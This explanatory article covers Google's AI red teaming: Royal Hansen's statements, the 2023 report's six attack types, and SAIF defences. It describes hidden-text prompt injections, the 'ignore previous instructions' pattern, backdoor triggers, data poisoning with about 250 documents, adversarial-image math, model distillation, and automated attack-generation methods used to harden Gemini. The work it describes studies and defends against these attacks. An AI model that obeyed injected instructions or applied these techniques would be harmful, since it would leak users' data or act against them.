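# Royal Hansen on AI red teaming and adversarial testing at Google

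## Who is Royal Hansen, and what does he mean by AI red teaming?

Royal Hansen is a vice president of engineering at Google who has led the company's work on privacy, safety and security. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly for Google about AI red teaming, in which friendly hackers attack an organisation's AI systems before real adversaries do. Google's AI Red Team does this work. In July 2023 the company published a report on the team's methods, and Hansen explained the findings in an interview that month. In December 2025 he described the same work to the US House of Representatives.

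He came to Google from finance. According to *Royal Hansen*, a profile by the Wall Street trade association SIFMA, he worked at Morgan Stanley and Fidelity before overseeing application security, data risk and business continuity at Goldman Sachs, and then IT risk and information security at American Express. Before the banks, he worked at @stake, a security startup that Symantec later bought. He told Congress that he joined Google because he realised every industry would need security "baked into their technology".

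Hansen's present job is not entirely clear. He testified in December 2025 as vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering, but the biography for the same hearing, *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), says in the past tense that he "most recently" led that team. The Delphi Economic Forum's undated profile, *Evan Kotsovinos*, lists Kotsovinos as the team's vice president. But Hansen's February 2026 byline still gave the title he had testified under.

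### From war games to corporate networks

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the Pentagon used war games and simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to test strategic decisions. A blue team played the United States and a red team played the Soviet Union. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) takes this history from a book by Micah Zenko and applies the idea to corporate security, where a red team plays the intruder to find weaknesses and see whether the defenders notice the attack and respond properly. Google's red team has done this for more than a decade. Its hackers pose as foreign governments, criminals, activists or malicious employees, and copy their motives, methods and favourite tools.

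Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that people use these terms loosely, so they define how Google uses them. Red teaming is an end-to-end simulation in which someone plays an attacker pursuing a specific goal in a specific scenario. Adversarial testing is narrower and suits the individual parts of a system. For a large language model, it usually means looking for prompts that cause unwanted behavior.

Two scenarios from the report show the difference between adversarial testing and red teaming, although Fabian and Crisp use them to illustrate kinds of attack. In one, a school uses a language model to mark sentences as grammatical or not. A tester could add a line to an ungrammatical sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and answer "correct", then check whether it does. This would be adversarial testing, because it tries one input on one component. In the other, attackers steal a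 company's model. They send a phishing email to an engineer, use the engineer's access to get onto the network, reach a colleague on the machine-learning team, and copy the model to their own server. A red team would act out all of these steps.

Hardly any step in the theft involves AI, which fits Fabian and Crisp's expectation that most attacks on AI systems will be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. A model that resists every hostile prompt anyone tries on it can still be stolen through an engineer's account, so a good score on prompt tests offers limited reassurance. Fabian and Crisp therefore want product engineers to do the adversarial testing themselves, with red-team exercises as a supplement.

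Hansen uses the term more broadly. In 2023 he described red teamers as "friendly hackers tasked with looking for security weaknesses in technology", which covers both practices. His written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), describes "automated red teaming", in which a Google team constantly attacks Gemini, the company's main AI model. His example is software that generates indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as an email. These attacks have a goal, which is to get sensitive information, but they target one model with one kind of attack. By the 2023 definitions, that is closer to adversarial testing than to a full simulated break-in.

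### The AI Red Team

Fabian and Crisp give the AI Red Team four goals. It works out how a simulated attack would affect users and products, and how to increase resilience. It tests whether an attacker could bypass the new AI-based detection and prevention tools in Google's core systems. It uses its results to help staff detect real attacks earlier, and its exercises give defenders practice. Finally, it teaches developers the risks of the AI they are putting into products and makes the case for security spending to the people who control budgets.

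Simulated attackers are only useful if they resemble real ones, so the team learns what hackers are currently doing from two Google threat-intelligence groups, Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, provides research on the newest attacks. These sources help the team decide which exercises to run first and how to design them. In a Google blog post announcing the report, Fabian adds a third source, the Trust and Safety staff who run their own red-team exercises on abusive content.

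The team also tries attacks from academic research on real Google products. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on attacking machine-learning systems, mostly under laboratory conditions, and Fabian and Crisp note that some of those attacks do not work on deployed products. They also worry that an attack that is fairly harmless against a model on its own can be catastrophic once the model is part of a larger product. For example, a trick that makes a chatbot talk nonsense does little harm by itself, but the same trick could expose private messages if the chatbot can read a user's mail. The team's tests may reveal a security hole, a privacy leak or a route to abuse.

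The AI red team does this alongside the traditional red team, and some attacks are hard to simulate without both. To tamper with a model from the inside, an attacker must either be a rogue employee or break into the network and reach the systems that train the model. Traditional red teamers know how to break in, and the AI specialists know how to attack the model once they have access. Fabian and Crisp expect real attackers to combine these skills, and they present the AI exercises as an addition to the ordinary ones.

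Other groups at Google besides the AI Red Team also do this kind of work. In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a slide deck for the hacker conference DEF CON, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues call their arrangement a "team of teams". Fabian led Google's security, privacy and machine-learning red teams, while Mikel Rodriguez led a separate red-and-blue team at DeepMind. Hansen does not say that the AI Red Team and "our internal Gemini team" are the same people, though a reader could easily assume so because his testimony describes them in consecutive sentences.

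In his most recent account, *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (2026), Fabian writes that the red team's mission is unchanged but that defenders' biggest blind spot is now an attacker who uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He advises red teams to build attacking agents of their own. They can begin by automating single steps, such as scouting a network or moving across it, and later combine them under a program that runs the whole attack. He addresses the profession generally and does not report how far Google's own team has got with this.

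### Where red teaming sits in SAIF

Fabian and Crisp call red teaming "only one tool", to be used with others such as penetration testing, security audits and quality assurance. The toolbox is the Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, which Google published in June 2023. Google lists six elements, and Hansen's written testimony explains what each involves:

- Expand strong security foundations: apply the protections that already work for ordinary software to AI systems.
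- Extend detection and response: watch what goes into and comes out of AI systems, and use threat intelligence to anticipate attacks.
- Automate defences: use AI to respond to incidents faster and on a larger scale.
- Harmonise platform-level controls: give every AI application in the organisation the same good protections.
- Adapt controls: keep testing, and change the protections as incidents, user feedback and exercises turn up problems.
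- Contextualise AI risks: assess the whole business process around a model as well as the model.

Red-team exercises come under the fifth.

### What Hansen has said, and when

Hansen's best-known line comes from the July 2023 interview with Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud. Venables first ran the interview in his newsletter on 20 July, and six days later published a slightly modified version in *The Prompt*, a Google Cloud series (Venables, 2023). Asked why AI needs a red team, Hansen answered that at Google "we believe" red teaming "will play a decisive role" in preparing every organisation for attacks on AI systems. He named the report's six types of attack and passed on its main lessons, including that some findings have no simple fix. He also said that Google began using machine learning in 2011 to spot odd behaviour on its internal networks, and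 that descendants of that work now help its red teams discover and test hacking techniques. This was one Google executive interviewing another for a company newsletter, and Venables did not press him for evidence that red teaming works.

On 17 December 2025, Hansen testified under oath before two US House subcommittees at a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security. Much of the hearing concerned a recent espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused the company's Claude model. Hansen's written statement covers the AI Red Team, the automated attacks on Gemini and the need for several layers of defence. In it he says organisations "can also conduct regular Red Team exercises", a milder recommendation than the one from 2023.

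Hansen mentioned red teaming only once in his spoken testimony, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). It came up in his opening remarks, in a list of practices on which Google had published advice. When a member asked what the government's cybersecurity agencies should put first if money were short, he said "Modernization", meaning the replacement of old and badly maintained technology. When another asked about baseline standards for commercial AI, he pointed to SAIF and to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body that Google co-founded. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* likewise reported that he pushed for more security standards. He kept returning to the image of the cobbler's children who have no shoes, and said that defenders have AI tools within reach and need to start using them.

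After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent the witnesses written questions. In one of his three to Hansen, he asked how cloud companies can contribute to the secure development of AI. Google's reply, under Hansen's name, describes risk reviews during product development and private releases of models to gather feedback. It does not mention red teams, though the question was an obvious opportunity to discuss them.

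Hansen (2026) returned to AI security in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* on 27 February 2026, advising companies to treat prompts like code because a hostile prompt resembles an older attack in which an intruder enters database commands into a web form. He mentioned AI red teams only near the end, among the topics on which Google had recently "pulled back the curtain". Three weeks later, the specialists Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) gave a fuller account in *How Google Does It*, which set out lessons from the AI Red Team.

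Hansen's argument against the "God-like designer" may be closer to a personal philosophy. According to the notes for an undated Google podcast on Podbean, he argues against the idea of an engineer who calculates every risk in advance, as if building a bridge, and prefers systems that work more like an immune system. This view is consistent with constant testing, because if nobody can list the dangers beforehand, somebody has to keep attacking the system to find them. The link to red teaming is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

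### Whose views are they?

Daniel Fabian, then head of Google Red Teams, and Jacob Crisp, then the company's global head of strategic response, wrote the 2023 report, not Hansen. The "decisive role" sentence appears almost unchanged in their report, in Fabian's blog post and in Hansen's interview, where Hansen adds the phrase about friendly hackers.

The testimony also reuses earlier Google text. Its two sentences on how Google adapted red teaming to AI, and on the AI Red Team's ties to traditional red teams, repeat Fabian's 2023 post nearly word for word. The sentence on automated red teaming follows a Google DeepMind post about Gemini's safeguards. Hansen's statement openly links to both posts, but the committee's printed record omits the links, so anyone who reads only that version will take the passages for Hansen's own prose. Parts of his introduction to SAIF also match Google's web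 page about the framework.

This is normal for an executive speaking on behalf of a company. Hansen put his name to these statements, gave some of them under oath, and can fairly be held to them. But the report, the blog post, the interview and the testimony don't corroborate one another on red teaming, because they are largely the same corporate text. Put carefully, Google holds that red teaming will be decisive, Fabian and Crisp made the case, and Hansen has endorsed it in public. His unscripted answers in Congress are better evidence of his own priorities, and there he talked about old technology and about getting AI tools to defenders.

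## What attacks does the 2023 report describe, and how do they work?

Fabian and Crisp list six types of attack as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the security field's term for how attackers behave. Google considered these six the "most relevant and realistic" for real adversaries, based on threat intelligence and more than a decade of building AI systems. The attacks differ most in the access they require. An attacker needs only an email for a prompt attack but usually needs access to the company's systems to plant a backdoor.

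The report illustrates each type of attack with one or two short scenarios, most of them imaginary. They have titles like "Angler's Luck" and "You're a Celebrity Now" and involve an unnamed web mail service or social network, so they don't reveal weaknesses in Google's own products. A few draw on real research, but in two cases the research shows something slightly different from what Fabian and Crisp conclude from it.

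### Prompt attacks

A prompt attack only requires getting text into the model's input. In the phishing scenario, a web mail service asks a language model to label each incoming email "phishing" or "legitimate". The phisher adds a paragraph in white text telling the model to answer "legitimate". The recipient can't see the paragraph, but the model reads it with the rest of the email. The phisher doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the attack fails.

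The trick can work because the service joins the developer's instructions and the email into one text. The grammar checker described earlier has the same flaw. Its developer pastes the student's sentence into a template after several worked examples, so the model receives an order hidden in the sentence in much the same form as the developer's own. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trace the vulnerability to this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

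The white-text email is an indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that Hansen described to Congress. Fabian and Crisp link to an early paper on the subject, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In its experiments, researchers planted instructions in the middle of a Wikipedia article, which a test search engine running on GPT-4 then read. They also put instructions inside an image.

Criminals now use attacks very similar to the 2023 scenario. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. It also contained hidden instructions that could lead the reader's AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The hypothetical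 phisher in the 2023 scenario only wanted to get past a filter, whereas these attackers hoped the assistant would help persuade the victim. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its other examples include a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

Attackers have also targeted security tools, as the phisher in the 2023 report did. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a group it calls UNC6780 used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and the language models that scan software for threats.

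Hidden prompts are still rare on the open web, and most are crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two further sources brought their collection to about 15,300 injections, about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Many were meant to annoy or detect bots, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers.

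They also tested the prompts in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models given plain text followed the prompts up to 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low, but a phisher who loses nothing when an email fails can send many of them.

Google ran a similar scan and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and a small number of malicious prompts, including some that would delete the files on a user's computer. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced techniques researchers had published.

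### Training data extraction

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can repeat them word for word. In the report's invented example, a company trains an email autocomplete feature on people's messages without protecting their privacy. An attacker types that John Doe has been missing a lot of work, starts a sentence about why he has not been able to come to the office, and lets the software finish it. If the model was trained on relevant emails, it may add that he was interviewing for a new job. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the product and a good guess about what the training data might contain.

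These models memorise text because developers train them to predict the next word, and remembering a document is the surest way to predict its next word. Many researchers nonetheless assumed that large models would memorise little, because they are trained on each text only a few times and perform almost as well on new text as on their training text.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed this assumption was wrong. They attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. First they had it generate 200,000 passages by each of three methods, one of which prompted the model with a few words from the web. Then they tried to work out which passages came from the training data, a task called membership inference.

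Their basic measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading those before it. Low perplexity alone was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also found dull, repetitive text predictable. The researchers therefore compared its score with a second opinion, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. If GPT-2 finds a passage easy to predict but the program cannot compress it much, the passage isn't merely repetitive, and GPT-2 has probably seen it before.

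The researchers selected 1,800 candidate passages across 18 combinations of methods, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. The best combination used web text as a starting point and the compression test, and 67% of its candidates were memorised. Most of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines, licences and error logs, but 16 passages contained contact details of private individuals.

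Fabian and Crisp say that the researchers extracted the name, address, email, phone number and fax number of "several individuals". The paper presents all five details for one person, who gave permission for their use as an example. The broader point still holds, since some of the sequences appeared in only one training document and larger models memorised more. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extended the research to models in commercial use.

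### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. To install one directly, an attacker must be able to change the model or persuade the victim to download a version the attacker has already changed.

The report's example is a language model that grades essays. Its developers have protected it against prompt injection but have forgotten to restrict access to the model itself. A student finds the model and trains it further to give the top grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The student then only has to include that word in an essay. A more serious version of the attack would make an abuse detector output "SAFE" whenever its input contained the trigger.

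Here the model is doing what its latest training taught it, rather than confusing whose instructions to follow. It behaves normally on every other essay, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem unless they happen to include the trigger.

Fabian and Crisp also use the term for something closer to traditional malware. Many formats for storing models can contain program code, so an attacker can publish a model that supposedly rates the photographs on your hard drive for beauty but contains hidden code that runs when you load it. Even a format that cannot hold code may be unsafe, because an attacker can exploit bugs in the software that opens the file. Fabian and Crisp conclude that companies should protect models with the same controls they apply to their software supply chain.

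Recent incidents support the supply-chain warning, although attackers often tamper with an add-on rather than the model itself. Mandiant reports that in February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found attackers distributing malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Users thought they were installing useful automation packages, but some contained remote-access tools and others stole information.

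### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a person understands correctly but a model gets badly wrong. A model may label a clear photograph of a dog as a cat, or a transcription system may transcribe a recording of one sentence as another. The attacker exploits the numerical patterns the model uses to distinguish one thing from another, rather than putting instructions in the input.

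In one scenario, a website compares uploaded photographs with a list of celebrities and puts any match in a gallery. The attacker wants to be in the gallery, and the website uses an open-source model that anyone can download. With a copy in hand, the attacker can apply the "fast gradient sign method". This calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then nudges all the pixels accordingly. In its basic form,

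altered image = original + ε × sign(gradient of the error),

where ε is a number small enough that the change looks like faint noise. To be mistaken for a particular celebrity, the attacker reverses the sign and reduces the error for that celebrity's name. Each change is tiny, but a photograph has a great many pixels and the changes all push the same way.

The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target model. In another scenario, a social network uses a private model to block unsafe pictures. Since attacks transfer reasonably well between models, the attacker works on a substitute and uploads altered pictures until one gets through. Fabian and Crisp judge that the harm could range from negligible to critical, depending entirely on what the classifier is for. An undeserved place in a celebrity gallery does little harm, but a failed safety filter can expose many people to material it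 was supposed to block.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning can produce the same result as a backdoor without any access to the model. The attacker changes the training data, and the developer then trains the model on it. In a second version of the essay example, someone gains access to the data used to train the grader and inserts "Serendipity" into every essay with the top grade. The model learns to associate the word with good marks.

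That attack still requires access to the company's files. If a model learns from the open web, the attacker can publish the poisoned material and wait for the developer to collect it. In the report's example, the attacker buys expired web domains that once carried articles about a politician, rewrites the articles to be more flattering, and hopes that a language model will learn to produce favorable text about the politician.

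To support this, Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset. In a dataset of 400 million items, that is 40,000 items. The paper they cite is about how cheaply someone could tamper with that many.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied collections such as LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million images with captions. Its publishers distribute a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one decides what later users will download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit a page just before the snapshot reaches it.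 Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit would stay in the copy that developers use for training.

The 0.01% is therefore the share that $60 could buy. The evidence that this share is enough for an attack to work comes from earlier experiments that the paper cites. In their own test, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. It misclassified the chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. These were image models, so neither result is strong evidence about whether an attacker could change a language model's output about a politician.

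A later study of language models casts doubt on measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

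The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents, about 0.00016% of the data, were enough to compromise it. If the attack had required 0.01% of the data, an attacker would have had to supply 26 million tokens, or roughly 15,500 documents of the length used in the study. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger training sets offer little protection and give attackers more places to plant them.

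In the experiment most similar to the essay grader, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The number 250 comes from a test of a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a subtle political bias may take more examples. In another test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked for the expired-domain method in two datasets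 and found no one using it. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Exfiltration

The last type of attack is stealing the model, which can be done in two ways. One is to break in and copy the file, as in the earlier phishing story. Fabian and Crisp note that such thefts were already happening, and link to a news story about the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model.

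The other way, now usually called model extraction or distillation, requires only a customer account. In a scenario called "Model Inception", a company sells access to a new kind of model, and a rival sets up a website offering the same service. When one of the rival's customers asks something new, the site passes the question to the original model and stores both the question and the answer. Once it has enough pairs, the rival trains its own model on them. The original model works normally throughout, and the rival's customers don't know that their questions are being used for training.

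Attacks of this kind have become large-scale and commercial. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google believes the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time. Most such attempts came from companies and researchers. During 2025, the Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hackers it tracks.

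Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This resembles "Model Inception", except that the other customers' requests helped hide the extraction and the companies wrote their own prompts.

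Both accounts come from the companies whose models were targeted. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) said that Google's report casts the company as "the victim and the hero", and called its description of extraction as theft "somewhat loaded". Anthropic says it identified the three companies it accuses from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Developers routinely distil their own models, so the companies are objecting to distillation without permission. Ordinary users of the original model are not usually at risk.

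### What the list lacks now that AI agents act

Prompt attacks, tampered add-ons and model extraction now appear in reports of real incidents. The evidence for training data extraction, adversarial examples and data poisoning still comes mainly from experiments. The bigger change since 2023 is that a successful attack can make an AI agent do the damage itself. In most of the report's scenarios, the model gives a wrong answer or reveals something it should not, and a person or another program then acts on it.

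*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is the same technique as the white text in the phishing email, but an agent that followed the hidden text would send money, whereas the email filter would only have mislabelled a message. Fabian and Crisp's warning about models inside larger products was mainly about access to sensitive data, and their list of attacks has no separate entry for an agent that misuses the permissions its owner gave it.

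The list also barely covers the tools and software an agent picks up as it works. Mandiant investigated a break-in at a software company where an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned, and the developer's side accepted it. The attacker then stole login tokens and released a self-copying program, the Shai-Hulud worm, into about 100 of the company's code repositories. Later, another employee installed a second poisoned package, published under the company's own name. The poisoning was in the software packages, and the assistant's training data was untouched. The incident combines an ordinary supply-chain attack with the trust a developer places in an assistant, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the six types.

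## How do test findings change Google's defences and SAIF?

SAIF's fifth element, which includes red teaming, is meant to turn test results into better protections. Hansen told Congress that this might involve updating a model's training data or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that it responds well to attempted attacks. A company can also use incidents and user feedback to reward good responses, a method called reinforcement learning. It can build checks for odd behaviour into the software that produces its models, and run regular red-team exercises. Hansen said Google had used the same techniques to defend Gmail, the Play Store and Chrome for many years.

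Hansen described the speed this requires more vividly in *SAIF*, an undated interview on The Secure Developer podcast that covers all six elements. He told the host, Guy Podjarny, that AI systems change so quickly that a company can't start a two-week software project every time it learns something. He prefers "a little more living system" that people tune almost constantly, with red-team exercises running nearly as often. His real-world example came from content safety rather than red teaming. Google's analysts judge whether material is harmful, and ideally their judgments would adjust the model directly, without a separate round of work on its classifiers.

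### Following one email through the loop

Gavish describes how the loop works for Gemini in Google Workspace, the company's suite of office software. The following example uses an invented attack to illustrate Google's steps. Suppose a tester sends an email containing white text that tells Gemini to find a security code elsewhere in the mailbox and put it into a link in its summary. Anyone who clicks the link sends the code to the attacker.

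Attacks may come from human red teamers, automated systems or outside researchers seeking a bug bounty. Google also collects attacks published by others. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it by technique and likely harm, and give it to the team responsible for the fix.

The quickest fix is to change rules that don't rely on AI, such as a filter that matches the wording of the attack, but an attacker can reword the email. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of the attack. Developers retrain their attack-detecting models on some of the variants and keep others for testing. They also rewrite the instructions for defences that run on language models, and train Gemini itself to ignore orders like the one in the email. Gavish reports that the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, though this figure doesn't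 measure how many attacks were stopped.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several layers that the next such email has to get past. A classifier looks for malicious instructions and tries to remove them before Gemini answers. If it misses the white text, Gemini still sees reminders around the email to stick to the user's task. If Gemini obeys the attacker anyway, another check removes links that Google considers suspicious and blocks images from outside addresses, which can leak data without a click. Gemini must also ask the user before taking some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. When a defence stops an attack, the user may see a notice explaining what happened.

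Finally, Google repeats the simulated attacks in products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence. The difference shows what the defence contributes. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

A full red-team exercise produces other kinds of findings, because it tests people and networks as well as the model. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the AI Red Team logs everything it does in detail, afterwards compares the log with what the defenders detected and missed, and then writes up the attack as a narrative for the teams concerned. Grzelak, Olive and Pande write in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* that engineers may then add an automatic scan for the weakness, write a new alert or change the design of the next product. Once a scan can catch the old problem, the red team is free to look for new ones.

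### What ordinary security can and can't fix

In his 2023 interview with Venables, Hansen said one lesson was that traditional controls, such as properly locking down systems and models, significantly reduce the risk from many attacks, and he singled out data poisoning and backdoors. Such controls would have kept the student away from the essay grader. He also said that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional ones.

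Access controls work less well when the attacker never touches the company's systems. For example, they would not stop someone from buying an expired web domain and filling it with poisoned text. Grzelak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can review billions of data points the way programmers review a change to software. They recommend tamper-evident records of where each dataset came from and a trust level for each source. They also want red teams to attack the tools companies build to sort training data, because these often have weak security.

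Hansen said that prompt attacks and harmful content may require several layers of safety models, and that developers should still check a model's inputs and outputs. His last lesson was that red-team findings can be hard to address and that some attacks "may not have simple fixes". Unlike a missing password rule, a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads has no obvious remedy, which is why the invented email needed so many defences.

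### Did the findings shape SAIF?

The 2023 report can't have shaped the original SAIF, which Google had published a month earlier. In the July interview, Hansen listed four risks that the framework was meant to reduce: theft of the model, poisoned training data, prompt injection and the extraction of confidential training data. Google names the same four on its SAIF website. They match four of the report's six types of attack; the other two are backdoors and adversarial examples. The red team's earlier work may have influenced both documents, but Hansen doesn't trace any part of SAIF to a particular test in either his interview or his testimony.

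The framework has since grown, and Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists 15 risks. These include "model evasion", which covers adversarial examples, and two kinds of tampering with models, which cover much of what the report calls backdoors. The map separates stealing a model from reverse engineering one, and it includes problems that the report did not list as attacks, such as using training data without authorisation. Among the protections, Google Cloud (2025) puts red teaming under "assurance controls", with vulnerability management and incident response, and puts adversarial training and testing under "model controls". This roughly matches Fabian and Crisp's distinction between attacking a whole system and testing one part.

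The largest addition is SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to AI agents. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone give the example of a customer-service agent that can cancel orders and make purchases, which makes prompt injection riskier than for an internal chatbot that only explains company procedures.

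Kotsovinos and Flynn list three new elements:

- A map of the risks that agents bring.
- Security features for Google's own agents, based on three principles: an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe.
- The donation of SAIF's risk data to the Coalition for Secure AI.

Google's *Focus on Agents* adds detail to the map, concentrating on two risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", meaning anything an agent does that its user did not intend. Rogue actions can result from attacks through hidden instructions or from mistakes, such as emailing the wrong Mike. The three controls are user approval, minimal permissions and logs of what the agent did and why. Google marks only the logs as new.

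This fills the main gap in the 2023 list, which had no entry for an agent that misuses its permissions. But Google does not attribute the change to its red team. The SAIF 2.0 announcement doesn't mention red teaming, and the examples in *Focus on Agents* are outside studies and an attack on ChatGPT plugins. The closest link is *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), which set out the three principles five months before the announcement. It describes how red teams, outside researchers and repeated tests check that an agent's defences work and find new weaknesses, but it doesn't identify a test that produced any of the principles.

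SAIF's self-assessment tools encourage other companies to test. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* asks whether they perform adversarial testing and training on their models, and the *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks whether they have tried prompt injection on their agents.

### Using AI to attack Gemini

The link between tests and defences is much clearer in the automated red teaming that Hansen described to Congress, in which Google generates attacks and then trains the model on them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the source of much of his wording, explains that Google automated the work because looking for these weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly.

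Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the test, which uses an AI agent that can read and send emails for a user. Google gives the agent an invented conversation in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the email.

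The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so a good malicious email has to work on many different ones. Google uses three methods to write it:

- **Actor Critic:** an attacking model suggests an email, and the target returns a score for how likely the attack is to succeed. The attacking model uses the score to revise the email and tries again.
- **Beam Search:** the attack starts with a plain request for the information and adds random pieces of text to the end. It keeps those that raise the chance of success and discards the others.
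- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning:** the attack searches for persuasive wording, but sees only the target's written replies. Google adapted it from a method for making models produce forbidden content such as hate speech.

Actor Critic and Beam Search use information about how close each failed attempt came to succeeding, which a criminal with an ordinary Gemini account would probably lack. Google deliberately made the attacks as strong as possible, because a model's resistance to weak ones reveals little.

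Google DeepMind used the resulting emails to harden Gemini, fine-tuning it on realistic scenarios in which the right response was to ignore the hidden order and do what the user had asked. It reports that this "significantly" lowered the success rate of attacks without much effect on normal tasks. The post doesn't include success rates from before and after the fine-tuning, so it's unclear from the post whether it stopped most attacks.

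Google DeepMind's results on defences proposed by outsiders are more informative, even without numbers. The defences tested included Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and self-reflection, in which the model checks its own response. These worked well against a fixed set of attacks but became much less effective once the attacks could adapt to them. Google DeepMind concluded that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security", and it acknowledges that determined attackers may still find ways past a hardened model.

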